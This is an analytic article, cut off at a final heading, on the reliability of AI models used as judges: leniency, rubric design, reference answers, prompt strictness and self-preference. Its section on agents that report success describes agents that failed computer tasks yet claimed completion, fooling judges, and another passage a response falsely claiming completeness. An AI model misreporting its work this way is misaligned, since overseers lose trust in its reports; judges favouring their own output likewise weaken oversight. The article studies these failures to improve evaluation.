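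If a judge passes any plausible answer, a model trained on its verdicts should learn to give more plausible answers without becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this happens when models train against their own verdicts with no reference answer.

DeepSeek-R1, one of two judges in the Russian-language memory benchmark *RUMBA* (2026), made 96 errors, an error rate of 6.2%. It labeled wrong answers correct in 21 of these cases, correct but too long in 11, and incomplete in 30. In the last group, it often detected that something was missing but not that the central claim was false. Those 30 errors don't inflate the score if the benchmark counts incomplete answers as wrong, but they do if it gives partial credit. By contrast, one of the two most frequent errors by the other judge, POLLUX, was labeling correct answers incomplete, which it did in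 19 cases.

AI judges commonly lean towards passing answers, but limited knowledge doesn't necessarily make a judge lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), humans checked an AI judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers about statutes. The judge passed only 3% of the wrong answers and failed 15% of the right ones, so it gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, compared with 72% from the humans. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Omissions are among the easiest faults to notice, and a judge that fails every answer with an omission will be strict however limited its knowledge.

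### A ten-criterion rubric marked by hand

Rubrics give the judge many chances to accept something that is nearly right, even though they should help by specifying what to look for. Suppose a candidate writes a briefing for a city council on whether to buy electric buses, and the rubric has ten criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | What the briefing contains | Correct verdict | Weak judge |
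|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommends one option | Recommends electric buses | Met | Met |
| 2. Compares purchase prices | Gives both prices | Met | Met |
| 3. Compares running costs over ten years | Compares them over one year | Not met | **Met** |
| 4. Names all three depots that need chargers | Names two | Not met | **Met** |
| 5. Uses no figures from before 2023 | One of nine figures is from 2019 | Not met | **Met** |
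| 6. Mentions the available grant | Nothing | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Includes a delivery timetable | Includes one | Met | Met |
| 8. Opens with a summary | Opens with one | Met | Met |
| 9. Discusses the risk of late delivery | Nothing | Not met | Not met |
| 10. Estimates the effect on fares | Nothing | Not met | Not met |

The briefing meets four of the ten criteria, so it should score 40%. The judge gets seven of the ten verdicts right, but its three mistakes are all wrong passes, so it reports 70%. If it also wrongly passed half of the unmet criteria in a better briefing that meets eight, that briefing would score 90% instead of 80%, and the gap between the two would shrink from 40 points to 20.

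The judge caught every complete omission but passed every near miss. A third briefing that met the same four criteria and left out the other six topics would correctly score 40%. That is 30 points below the first briefing, though the third is no worse by the rubric's standard. This kind of judge therefore rewards candidates that write something under every heading, and its specificity depends on how a candidate fails as well as how often.

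Missed penalties inflate the score further. Suppose that criterion 5 instead takes away two points if the briefing uses an outdated figure, leaving nine points to earn. The correct score is 4 − 2 = 2 points out of 9, or 22%. The judge awards six points and misses the penalty, so it reports 6 out of 9, or 67%.

### How accurately judges check criteria

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, included an early test of judges on rubrics of this kind. Its rubrics break 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements. The researchers marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judges' verdicts with their own. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

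| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These models are long out of date. GPT-4o-mini scored not far above chance, and models trained to reason before answering did better than GPT-4o. The figures are averages across papers and don't show how often each judge passed wrong answers, so they can't show whether the weaker judges were also more lenient.

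Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and more recent test, RuVerBench, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with one piece of AI work. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90% and then settled the rest. About two-thirds of the items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The others concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. The paper reports balanced accuracy instead of precision and recall. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one.

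| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, came within four points of Claude Opus 4.7 on research reports but was 13 points behind on coding records. Length is probably part of the reason, since the evidence for one criterion may be scattered among dozens of steps in a coding record. A small judge that is adequate on short work could still do badly on long work with the same kind of rubric.

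Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge passes too much or fails too much, but another experiment gives some evidence that the weakest judges passed too much on coding records. Peng and colleagues retested six judges on a fifth of the items with a prompt that required each criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding records, this raised the balanced accuracy of the two weakest judges, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS 120B, by 11.8 and 8.5 points, and lowered the strongest judge's, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2. A stricter prompt mostly turns passes into fails, so it should help only a judge that was passing too much. However, the coding part of that subset probably contained only about 30 unmet criteria, so a few changed verdicts could move the result by several points. On research reports, the stricter prompt did not consistently help the weaker judges.

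### Partly met criteria

Peng and colleagues read through the errors of leading judges and found two main kinds. Sometimes the judge accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, so it misses a fault and gives a wrong pass. Other times it adds demands that the criterion does not contain, such as a particular wording, so it invents a fault and gives a wrong fail.

The wrong passes are similar in that the judge found something of the right kind and did not check further. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its statistical test and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion required all information to fall between 2019 and 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that stated this period but used older evidence in places. GPT-5.4 identified some repetitive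 tests that a coding agent had merged, as required, but missed others that the agent had left unmerged.

Judges sometimes apply a more familiar criterion instead of the one they were given. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to check that an agent wrote to its user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and the judge passed it because the user had written in English. In another case, an assistant refused to reveal a password but told the user about a confidential instruction. The criterion concerned the instruction, but the judge passed the assistant for protecting the password.

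The human labellers had to find positive evidence that a criterion was met, whereas a judge that passes by default accepts the work unless it finds a fault. Their guidelines told them not to infer that a criterion was met because the behaviour seemed reasonable or because they saw no violation. A stated plan to do something did not count as having done it.

This suggests that the wording of a criterion affects which way a weak judge errs. A judge that searches badly may miss something the criterion requires and wrongly fail the work, or miss something it prohibits and wrongly pass the work. This is a conjecture, because Peng and colleagues did not sort their errors this way. The table-row example also shows that judges can pass work that lacks a required item but contains a near match.

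A judge's strictness can also vary with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and more permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding and strict on reports. The three leading judges also made largely different mistakes, so good judges, at least, do not seem to fail on one common set of difficult criteria. On average, two of them shared only 16% of their combined errors on reports and 21% on coding.

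### Several requirements in one criterion

A criterion that contains several requirements can distort a score even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a criterion worth six points requires at least one of three pieces of advice. A response with one of them earns all six points, but it would earn only two if the rubric listed the three separately at two points each. A criterion that requires all three has the opposite effect. A response with two of them earns nothing, but it would earn four points if they were listed separately.

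Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. They split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them and had the same judge mark the same responses again. Across six candidates and two judges, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 1.3 to 2.7. With both kinds split, scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and the ranking of the six candidates did not change. Because splitting the two kinds moved scores in opposite directions, the results rule out the explanation that the judge simply became harsher on the second marking.

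Splitting criteria mostly raised scores on MentalHealthBench, by up to 1.75 points. More than half of that benchmark's "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. A response that has one of several listed faults receives the full penalty under the original rubric but only a fraction of it after the split.

These changes don't prove that the original scores were too high. As Dixit and Hosseini point out, a physician may have meant that any one of the listed items deserves full credit. But that choice changes the scores by a few points, which is comparable to the gap between neighbouring models on many leaderboards.

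A weak judge may add its own errors to this effect. An "all of" criterion requires several checks but allows only one verdict, and a judge that passes it when only most of the items are present makes the mistake shown in row 4 of the bus rubric. It is not yet known whether weak judges wrongly pass bundled criteria more often than single ones. Peng and colleagues set out to remove criteria that combined several independent conditions, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence on this question.

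### Criteria that describe faults

Some rubrics include criteria that describe a fault and deduct points if the work contains it. A judge that misses the fault therefore gives too high a score. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, in which four of five judges were lenient, relies heavily on such criteria. One question asked what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The rubric offered 37 points for the correct names, the reason for them and the style of the answer. The response from Muse Spark, a model made by Meta, earned none of these points. It also lost 26 points for six faults, including three names that belong to other sums of money, an invented name for the 50,000 dinar note and an invented explanation, so its score was −26/37, or −70%. A judge that missed only the two faults worth five points each would give −43%, and one that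 missed all six would give zero.

The experts wrote these criteria after seeing each response, and only for faults they had found in it. Every listed fault was therefore present, at least in the expert's opinion, so a judge could overlook a fault but could not penalise one that was absent. Mistakes on these criteria could only raise the score, so even a judge with no general leaning would tend to look lenient. GPT-5.4 was slightly strict overall, so it must have withheld enough credit on the positive criteria to outweigh any faults it missed. The finding about the other four judges may not hold for rubrics with a fixed list of penalties, where a judge can also penalise a fault that isn't there.

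All five judges' scores were further from the experts' on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. The study attributes this to criteria that depend on a native speaker's unstated knowledge, such as whether a phrase sounds natural in Iraqi dialect. This explanation would fit the results on questions that judges cannot answer. But the study compared whole questions, not individual criteria, and only one expert marked each response, so some of the difference may come from experts being less consistent on cultural questions.

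### Agents that report success

When the candidate is an agent that carries out a task, the judge also reads the agent's own account of its work. Sun and colleagues used a strong AI model, with human checks, to sort the errors that judges made on computer tasks. About two-thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks that the judge accepted, and for every judge the share was at least 48%. Across judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one. In many of the hardest cases, the agent failed the task but ended by saying it had finished.

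To find out what the judges relied on, the researchers removed parts of the record. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Different selections of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge did. Judges also found it harder to catch failures that depend on reading the screen, such as an agent misreading it, than planning mistakes, which are visible in the text.

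Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely much more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots, and that a confident claim of success can therefore fool them. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Judges became less accurate without the text, so the text helped them overall, and the drop in accuracy does not show how many wrong passes the text had caused. A direct test would add a false claim of success to the record of a failed attempt, or delete one the agent had made, and check whether the verdict changed.

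The researchers also trained two judges of their own on about 100,000 marked attempts, with a second stage of training aimed at false claims of success. The larger one, at 35 billion parameters, passed 14% of failed attempts, compared with 54% for Qwen3-VL-30B, an ordinary model of similar size. Training can evidently teach a small judge to look for faults behind a confident report, but it also made this one reject 15% of successful attempts, while Qwen rejected almost none.

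## Choosing a judge and what to give it

Most testers pick an existing model as the judge rather than train their own. They also decide whether to show it a reference answer and a rubric, write its instructions and set its reasoning effort. Whether to show a reference answer is probably the most important of these choices, because it largely determines how much the choice of model matters.

### The model

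*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested whether a judge has to be a strong model, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. These included short answers, essays and drawings that the candidates described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, first extracted each question's marking scheme from the published exam documents. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each. As judges, the same six combinations of model and effort level each marked every answer three times.

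Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges treating particular answers differently. Higher reasoning effort raised Luna's own score from 79.0% to 93.4% but changed the marks Luna gave as a judge by only 0.1 points.

Two more expensive models, Sol and Claude Opus 5, then marked every answer once at each of the same three effort levels. Averaged over effort levels, the marks were 88.1% from Luna and 86.6% from Sol, and 86.3% from Sonnet 5 and 84.9% from Opus 5. In both families the cheaper model gave marks only about 1.5 points higher. No human marked these answers, so the higher marks could be the correct ones.

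The candidates' marks averaged near 87%, so the judges saw few wrong answers that they could have passed, which limits what the experiment can show about leniency. The experiment did include a blank answer sheet, which scored zero in all 432 markings, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99.0%. The judges could therefore recognise the two extremes, but a judge that fails a blank answer, the easiest kind to fail, may still pass a near miss. The cheap judges were also recent and able models, so the result may not hold for much weaker ones, such as the small open models that passed half of the failed computer tasks.

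*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested cheap judges on proofs that were mostly wrong. Human experts had marked 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems from 0 to 7, and only 34% had earned a 6 or 7, which counted as a pass. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the candidate's proof. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS 120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86%, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third cheap judge, Gemma 4 31B, was measurably worse at 79.5%. Marking the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS and $32.45 with Opus.

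Judges with similar agreement can give very different scores. Only the cheap judges marked all 1,000 proofs. The error rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Failing proofs passed | Passing proofs failed | Reported pass rate (true rate 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% | 42% |
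| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% | 51% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16% | 9% | 42% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 7% | 22% | 31% |

DeepSeek's reported rate was almost exactly right because it wrongly passed about as many proofs as it wrongly failed. GPT-OSS agreed with the humans only three points less often than DeepSeek did, but its reported rate was eight points too high. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof let through the fewest bad ones but also rejected more than a fifth of the good ones. Grayzel predicted that this rule would also have the highest agreement with the humans on 600 proofs held back for checking. It only tied with the other combinations in agreement, but it again passed the fewest bad proofs.

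The expensive judges were still better at ranking proofs by quality. On the sample of 200, their marks had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human marks, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. All the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so none could reproduce the partial credit that humans often gave. A tester who needs only a pass rate can therefore consider a cheap judge, but one who needs finely graded marks has more reason to pay for an expensive one.

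### The reference answer

The judges in both experiments had a reference answer for most or all of the questions. To test how much the reference answers contributed, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the exam questions and had the six cheap judges mark the same answers again. Agreement here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges.

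| What the judge saw | Agreement | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 | none (baseline) |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Removing the criteria changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent. The typical spread between candidates' marks also shrank to 68% of its original size, so the judges were worse at telling candidates apart. The spread stayed about the same on a mathematics question and a civics question whose answers the judges could work out themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, it fell to about a third. This agrees with the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, in which judges marked poorly when they could not answer the question.

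The 7.4-point rise may understate the effect for weaker candidates, because good answers leave little room for marks to rise. The evidence is limited, though, because each judge marked each answer only once in the reduced conditions and the figures on spread come mainly from five questions. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with no marking scheme. The judges gave the candidates' essays nearly identical marks under every condition, either because the essays were equally good or because the judges could not tell them apart, so these questions provide little evidence about whether criteria help.

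Grayzel's results are consistent with the view that much of a judge's accuracy comes from having a reference solution. The judges in that study saw only the reference solution and a general four-level scale, not the marking scheme for each problem. Grayzel also cites a similar study without reference solutions, in which cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the leading ones.

When a question has no single right answer, other information can help the judge. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged information" for anything that the judge sees and the candidate does not, such as a worked solution, advice on what to look for, search results or a description of an image. The paper reports tests on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts for which the judge must pick the better of two responses. With written guidelines, the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash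 improved from 82.1% to 88.0% correct, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro without help (88.1%). With the same kind of help, Pro rose to 94.4%.

The guidelines therefore made the weak judge as good as the strong one had been without them, but left the gap between the two about as wide as before. In the exam study, by contrast, the gap between cheap and expensive judges nearly disappeared, perhaps partly because an official answer leaves the judge much less to work out than a guideline covering hundreds of prompts. Zhou and colleagues also derived some of the guidelines from rated responses in the benchmark itself, so part of the gain may not carry over to new material.

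In a second test, on 269 questions about images, the researchers compared different kinds of help. A reference answer raised the judges' correlation with human ratings by more than 0.20, while an image description without a reference answer raised it by at most 0.07. The benefit was largest on hard questions. However, the extra information did not reduce Gemini Pro's tendency to prefer its own answers. In both tests, judges compared two responses, so the results do not show whether the help made judges pass fewer wrong answers.

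### The rubric

A legal memo or a council briefing has no official answer, so the judge needs a rubric that describes what good work contains. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested letting the judge write its own rubric. For each of 1,147 pairs of responses, the judge had to choose the one that humans preferred. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the responses.

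Seven judges chose correctly 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with human-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, reached 73.4% with human-written rubrics, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro reached 60.4% with its own. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap with human-written rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash did better with two human-written criteria per task (75.4%) than with a full rubric of its own (58.0%).

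Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with human criteria. The generated rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one. Some of the omissions reversed the verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response with an invented rate of 3% to one that asked the user for the rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL database query to another format. The generated rubric rewarded a partial converter that claimed to be complete and penalised a response that honestly limited its scope.

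A judge can therefore apply every criterion in an unsuitable rubric correctly and still approve bad work. A stronger judge may not help, because the mistake is in the rubric. The exam study avoided this problem because GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the examiners' published marking schemes and did not have to decide what a good answer was.

A good rubric doesn't prevent every error either. Even with human-written criteria, the best judges in *RubricBench* chose wrongly about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, then chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better. A program that combines separate verdicts by a fixed formula would at least stop the judge from letting other qualities outweigh a requirement.

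More elaborate ways of presenting a rubric have not reliably improved marking. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four benchmarks with expert marks, covering essays, biology and harmful requests. Giving the judge a single plain rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Breaking the rubric into finer criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods, and automatic prompt optimisation often fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples. A list of items had no consistent advantage overall, though it may help small models or tasks with many criteria. These tasks called for a numeric mark, so the results may not apply to rubrics that experts wrote as separate yes-or-no checks.

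### The prompt

Stricter instructions may make a judge less lenient without making it more accurate. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judge designs, their longest prompt cut the share of errors that were wrong passes from 81% to 52%, but accuracy did not improve.

The error counts for individual judges, calculated from the published rates, show why that fall is not necessarily an improvement. Each model gave 1,200 verdicts with each prompt.

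| Judge | Wrong passes, short prompt | Wrong passes, long prompt | Wrong fails, short prompt | Wrong fails, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten judges | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

DeepSeek's measured leniency fell from 83% to 29% only because it rejected 50 more right answers. It passed slightly more wrong answers than before. GPT-OSS passed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones in exchange. Only Gemini, which had been by far the most lenient, clearly benefited.

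Some of the new wrong fails may have come from judges following their instructions. The long prompt required judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response for one critical error even if the answer looked plausible. The correct labels came largely from the judges' majority verdict, so a judge that rejected a right answer for faulty working could be counted as wrong.

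A stricter judge is more accurate only if it rejects more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. Suppose a new prompt makes the judge in the running example pass 80% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, instead of 95% and 30%. Every score falls by 15 points, but the judge's discrimination J is still 0.65, so it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A candidate that is right 40% of the time now scores 41% instead of 56%, which is nearly correct, but one that is right 90% of the time scores 73.5% instead of 88.5%. The reported gap between the two candidates is 32.5 points under both prompts, although the true gap is 50.

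Peng and colleagues found a similar result in their rubric test, where strict wording helped the weakest judges on coding records and hurt the strongest. The safest approach is to test a prompt on work with trusted labels and count both kinds of error.

More detail can help when it gives the judge information it needs. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how toxic sentences were on a scale of 1 to 7. The average bias relative to human ratings fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, which described each level of the scale and gave more examples. A scale from −3 to 3 produced much higher toxicity ratings than the other scales they tested, probably because judges treated zero as neutral rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

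### Reasoning effort

When the judge has a reference answer, extra reasoning seems to barely change its average marks. The 60-design comparison found no effect, with 623 errors in 18,000 verdicts at medium reasoning effort and 644 in 18,000 at low effort.

Without a reference answer, reasoning probably matters more, because the judge has to work out part of the answer itself. When *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* removed the official answers, Luna's marks differed from the consensus that judges had reached with the full marking scheme by an average of 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 points at high effort. Restoring the official answers would have helped much more than the extra effort did.

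Higher effort also made marks more repeatable. With the full marking scheme, Luna's marks for the same answer typically varied by 8.0 points at low effort and 3.8 at high effort. This variation averages out over many answers but could matter on a small test.

The effect of effort also depends on the model. Grayzel found that it made a large difference to GPT-OSS 120B's proof marking and almost none to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini agreed with humans on 84% of proofs at both its default and high effort settings, and the default cost about a quarter as much.

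### An admission test for judges

A tester can set minimum standards for the judge before looking at any benchmark scores, and use only a judge that meets them. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of military planning. Candidates read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and write a brief, which the judge marks against 74 to 170 expert-written criteria.

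Four qualified planners first marked the same 190 items, drawn from ten briefs, with the same information that the judge would have. They split two against two on 26 items, which left 164 with a majority verdict. A judge had to pass two thresholds on those items:

- Its agreement with the majority, corrected for chance, had to be at least as high as the planners' average agreement with one another, which was 0.43.
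- Its F1 score on failed items had to be at least 0.80. F1 combines the share of the judge's fails that the experts also failed with the share of the experts' fails that the judge caught.

| Judge | Chance-corrected agreement | F1 on failed items | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict rules | 0.54 | 0.82 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, softened rules | 0.46 | 0.77 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict rules | 0.43 | 0.78 | No |
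| GPT-5.5, strict rules | 0.41 | 0.74 | No |
| Claude Opus 5, strict rules | 0.34 | 0.66 | No |

Both thresholds are needed. The experts failed 66% of the items, so a judge that failed every item would have an F1 of 0.79, just below the F1 threshold, but its chance-corrected agreement would be zero. With softer rules, GPT-5.6 stayed above the agreement threshold, but the F1 threshold excluded it.

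The standard is lower than it seems, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's and easier to agree with. In a fairer comparison, the researchers left out each planner in turn. Agreement with the majority of the other three averaged 0.46 for the judge and 0.52 for the omitted planner. The sample is also small, so a rough 95% interval for the admitted judge's agreement runs from 0.41 to 0.67, which includes values below the threshold.

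A judge can meet both thresholds and still inflate scores by being lenient. Suppose that experts fail 66 of 100 items, and a judge fails 50 of those and 3 of the other 34. Its F1 is 0.84 and its chance-corrected agreement is 0.61, so it comfortably meets both thresholds. Yet it passes 47 items, while the experts pass 34. A useful third requirement would be that the judge's pass rate on the expert-marked sample be close to the experts'.

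In *MA-Bench*, the admitted judge and the experts failed nearly the same share of the ordinary criteria, 58% and 60%. The judge looks more lenient across all items, where it failed 57% and the experts 66%, but almost all of that difference comes from criteria that describe mistakes, where "fail" means that the brief avoided the mistake. Those criteria confused the human markers as well, and the researchers later corrected the wording of 13 of them.

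A judge's strictness varies with the task, so an admission test has to use the same kind of work as the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 was the harshest of the four judges on the Taiwanese exam questions, but on the planning briefs its scores averaged about nine points higher than the admitted judge's.

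## When a model marks its own work or that of its family

A judge that marks other models' work accurately may still mark its own too highly. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to mark its own output, or that of its model family, higher than equally good output by others. Developers often use one model both to do a task and to mark the result, and many benchmarks include the judge or a closely related model among the candidates.

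*Agents-as-Peers* found that self-marks tracked accuracy much less closely than peer marks did. But a high self-mark doesn't by itself show self-preference, because the work may be good or the judge may give every candidate high marks. To separate these explanations, several judges must all mark the same set of candidates.

### Isolating self-preference

Suppose models A, B and C answer the same questions, and each marks all three sets of answers. The table shows the percentage of each set that each model passes, with self-marks in bold.

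| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Candidate's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **63** | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| B | 50 | **63** | 67 | 60 |
| C | 37 | 47 | **66** | 50 |
| Judge's mean | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

The self-marks are almost equal, but A does good work and marks harshly, while C does poor work and marks generously. To remove both effects, take the self-mark, subtract the candidate's mean and the judge's mean, and add back the grand mean of all nine marks:

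- A: 63 − 70 − 50 + 60 = +3
- B: 63 − 60 − 60 + 60 = +3
- C: 66 − 50 − 70 + 60 = +6

The result is the *residual*, the part of the mark that neither the quality of the work nor the judge's general leniency explains. A's residual is positive even though A marks its own work lower than the other judges do.

The residual understates self-preference because both means include the score a judge gives its own answers. Judge C gives A's answers 7 points more than judge B does. Judge B gives C's answers 47, so C would give itself 54 if it treated its own answers like A's. It gives itself 66, and the 12-point difference is twice its residual. The understatement is much smaller when the table has many models.

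### Eleven models marking one another

*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied this subtraction to a far larger table. Eleven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered 300 questions about images, with each question presented in 16 ways and each version run three times. Each model then marked all 158,400 conversations against reference answers.

The average pass rate ranged from 40.4% to 72.0% across judges and from 33.4% to 62.9% across candidates. Changing the judge could therefore move a score about as much as changing the candidate, even though the judges had reference answers. All eleven self-residuals were positive, averaging 2.6 points. The largest, 12.9 points, was for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest and weakest model. Allowing for the shrinkage, it gave itself about 15 points more than the rest of the table would predict.

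Teja and colleagues conclude that self-marking mainly raises the scores of the lowest-ranked models. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, because the second-weakest, Ministral-3-8B, had the smallest residual, at 0.5 points.

The subtraction also assumes that a generous judge adds the same number of points to every candidate's score. But a judge with a low J narrows the gaps between candidates, overrating weak ones relative to strong ones. If the weakest candidate is also a poor judge, its residual will be positive even without self-preference. This effect equals the product of two differences, the judge's J minus the average J and the candidate's true score minus the average true score.

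Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 26% of the time by the majority verdict of all eleven judges, compared with 48% for the average model. If its J were 0.3 below average, that alone would give it a residual of about 6 points. So ordinary weak judging may explain perhaps half of the 12.9 points. But weak judging has almost no effect on the residuals of candidates of average ability, so it can't easily explain why all eleven were positive.

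### Ranking answers instead of scoring them

Rankings remove differences in how generously judges score, because every judge has the same set of places to assign. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

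The places in this table are calculated from the published differences and from how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Average place given by the others | Average place given by itself | Difference in places | Own score minus others' score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
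| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It evidently gives all models low scores, so a tester who looked only at its scores would think it underrated its own answers.

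Here the weakest candidate, Qwen 3.8 27B, favoured itself the least, the opposite of the result for image questions. Claude Opus 5's self-preference looks moderate partly because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, so it could move them up by only one place, which it did almost every time.

This comparison uses the other seven models as the standard, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol correctly gave its own answers higher scores than the other models did, the measure would still count the difference as self-preference.

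Hiding which model wrote each answer makes little difference to self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its author on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to the style or content of the answers rather than to information about who wrote them.

Using a sibling model as the judge doesn't help much either. Judges placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. We can use the 1.22 figure to separate a judge's preference for its own answers, about 1.4 places relative to judges from other families, from its preference for its sibling's, about 1.2. The problem may extend beyond families, since earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

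### Criteria that a program can check

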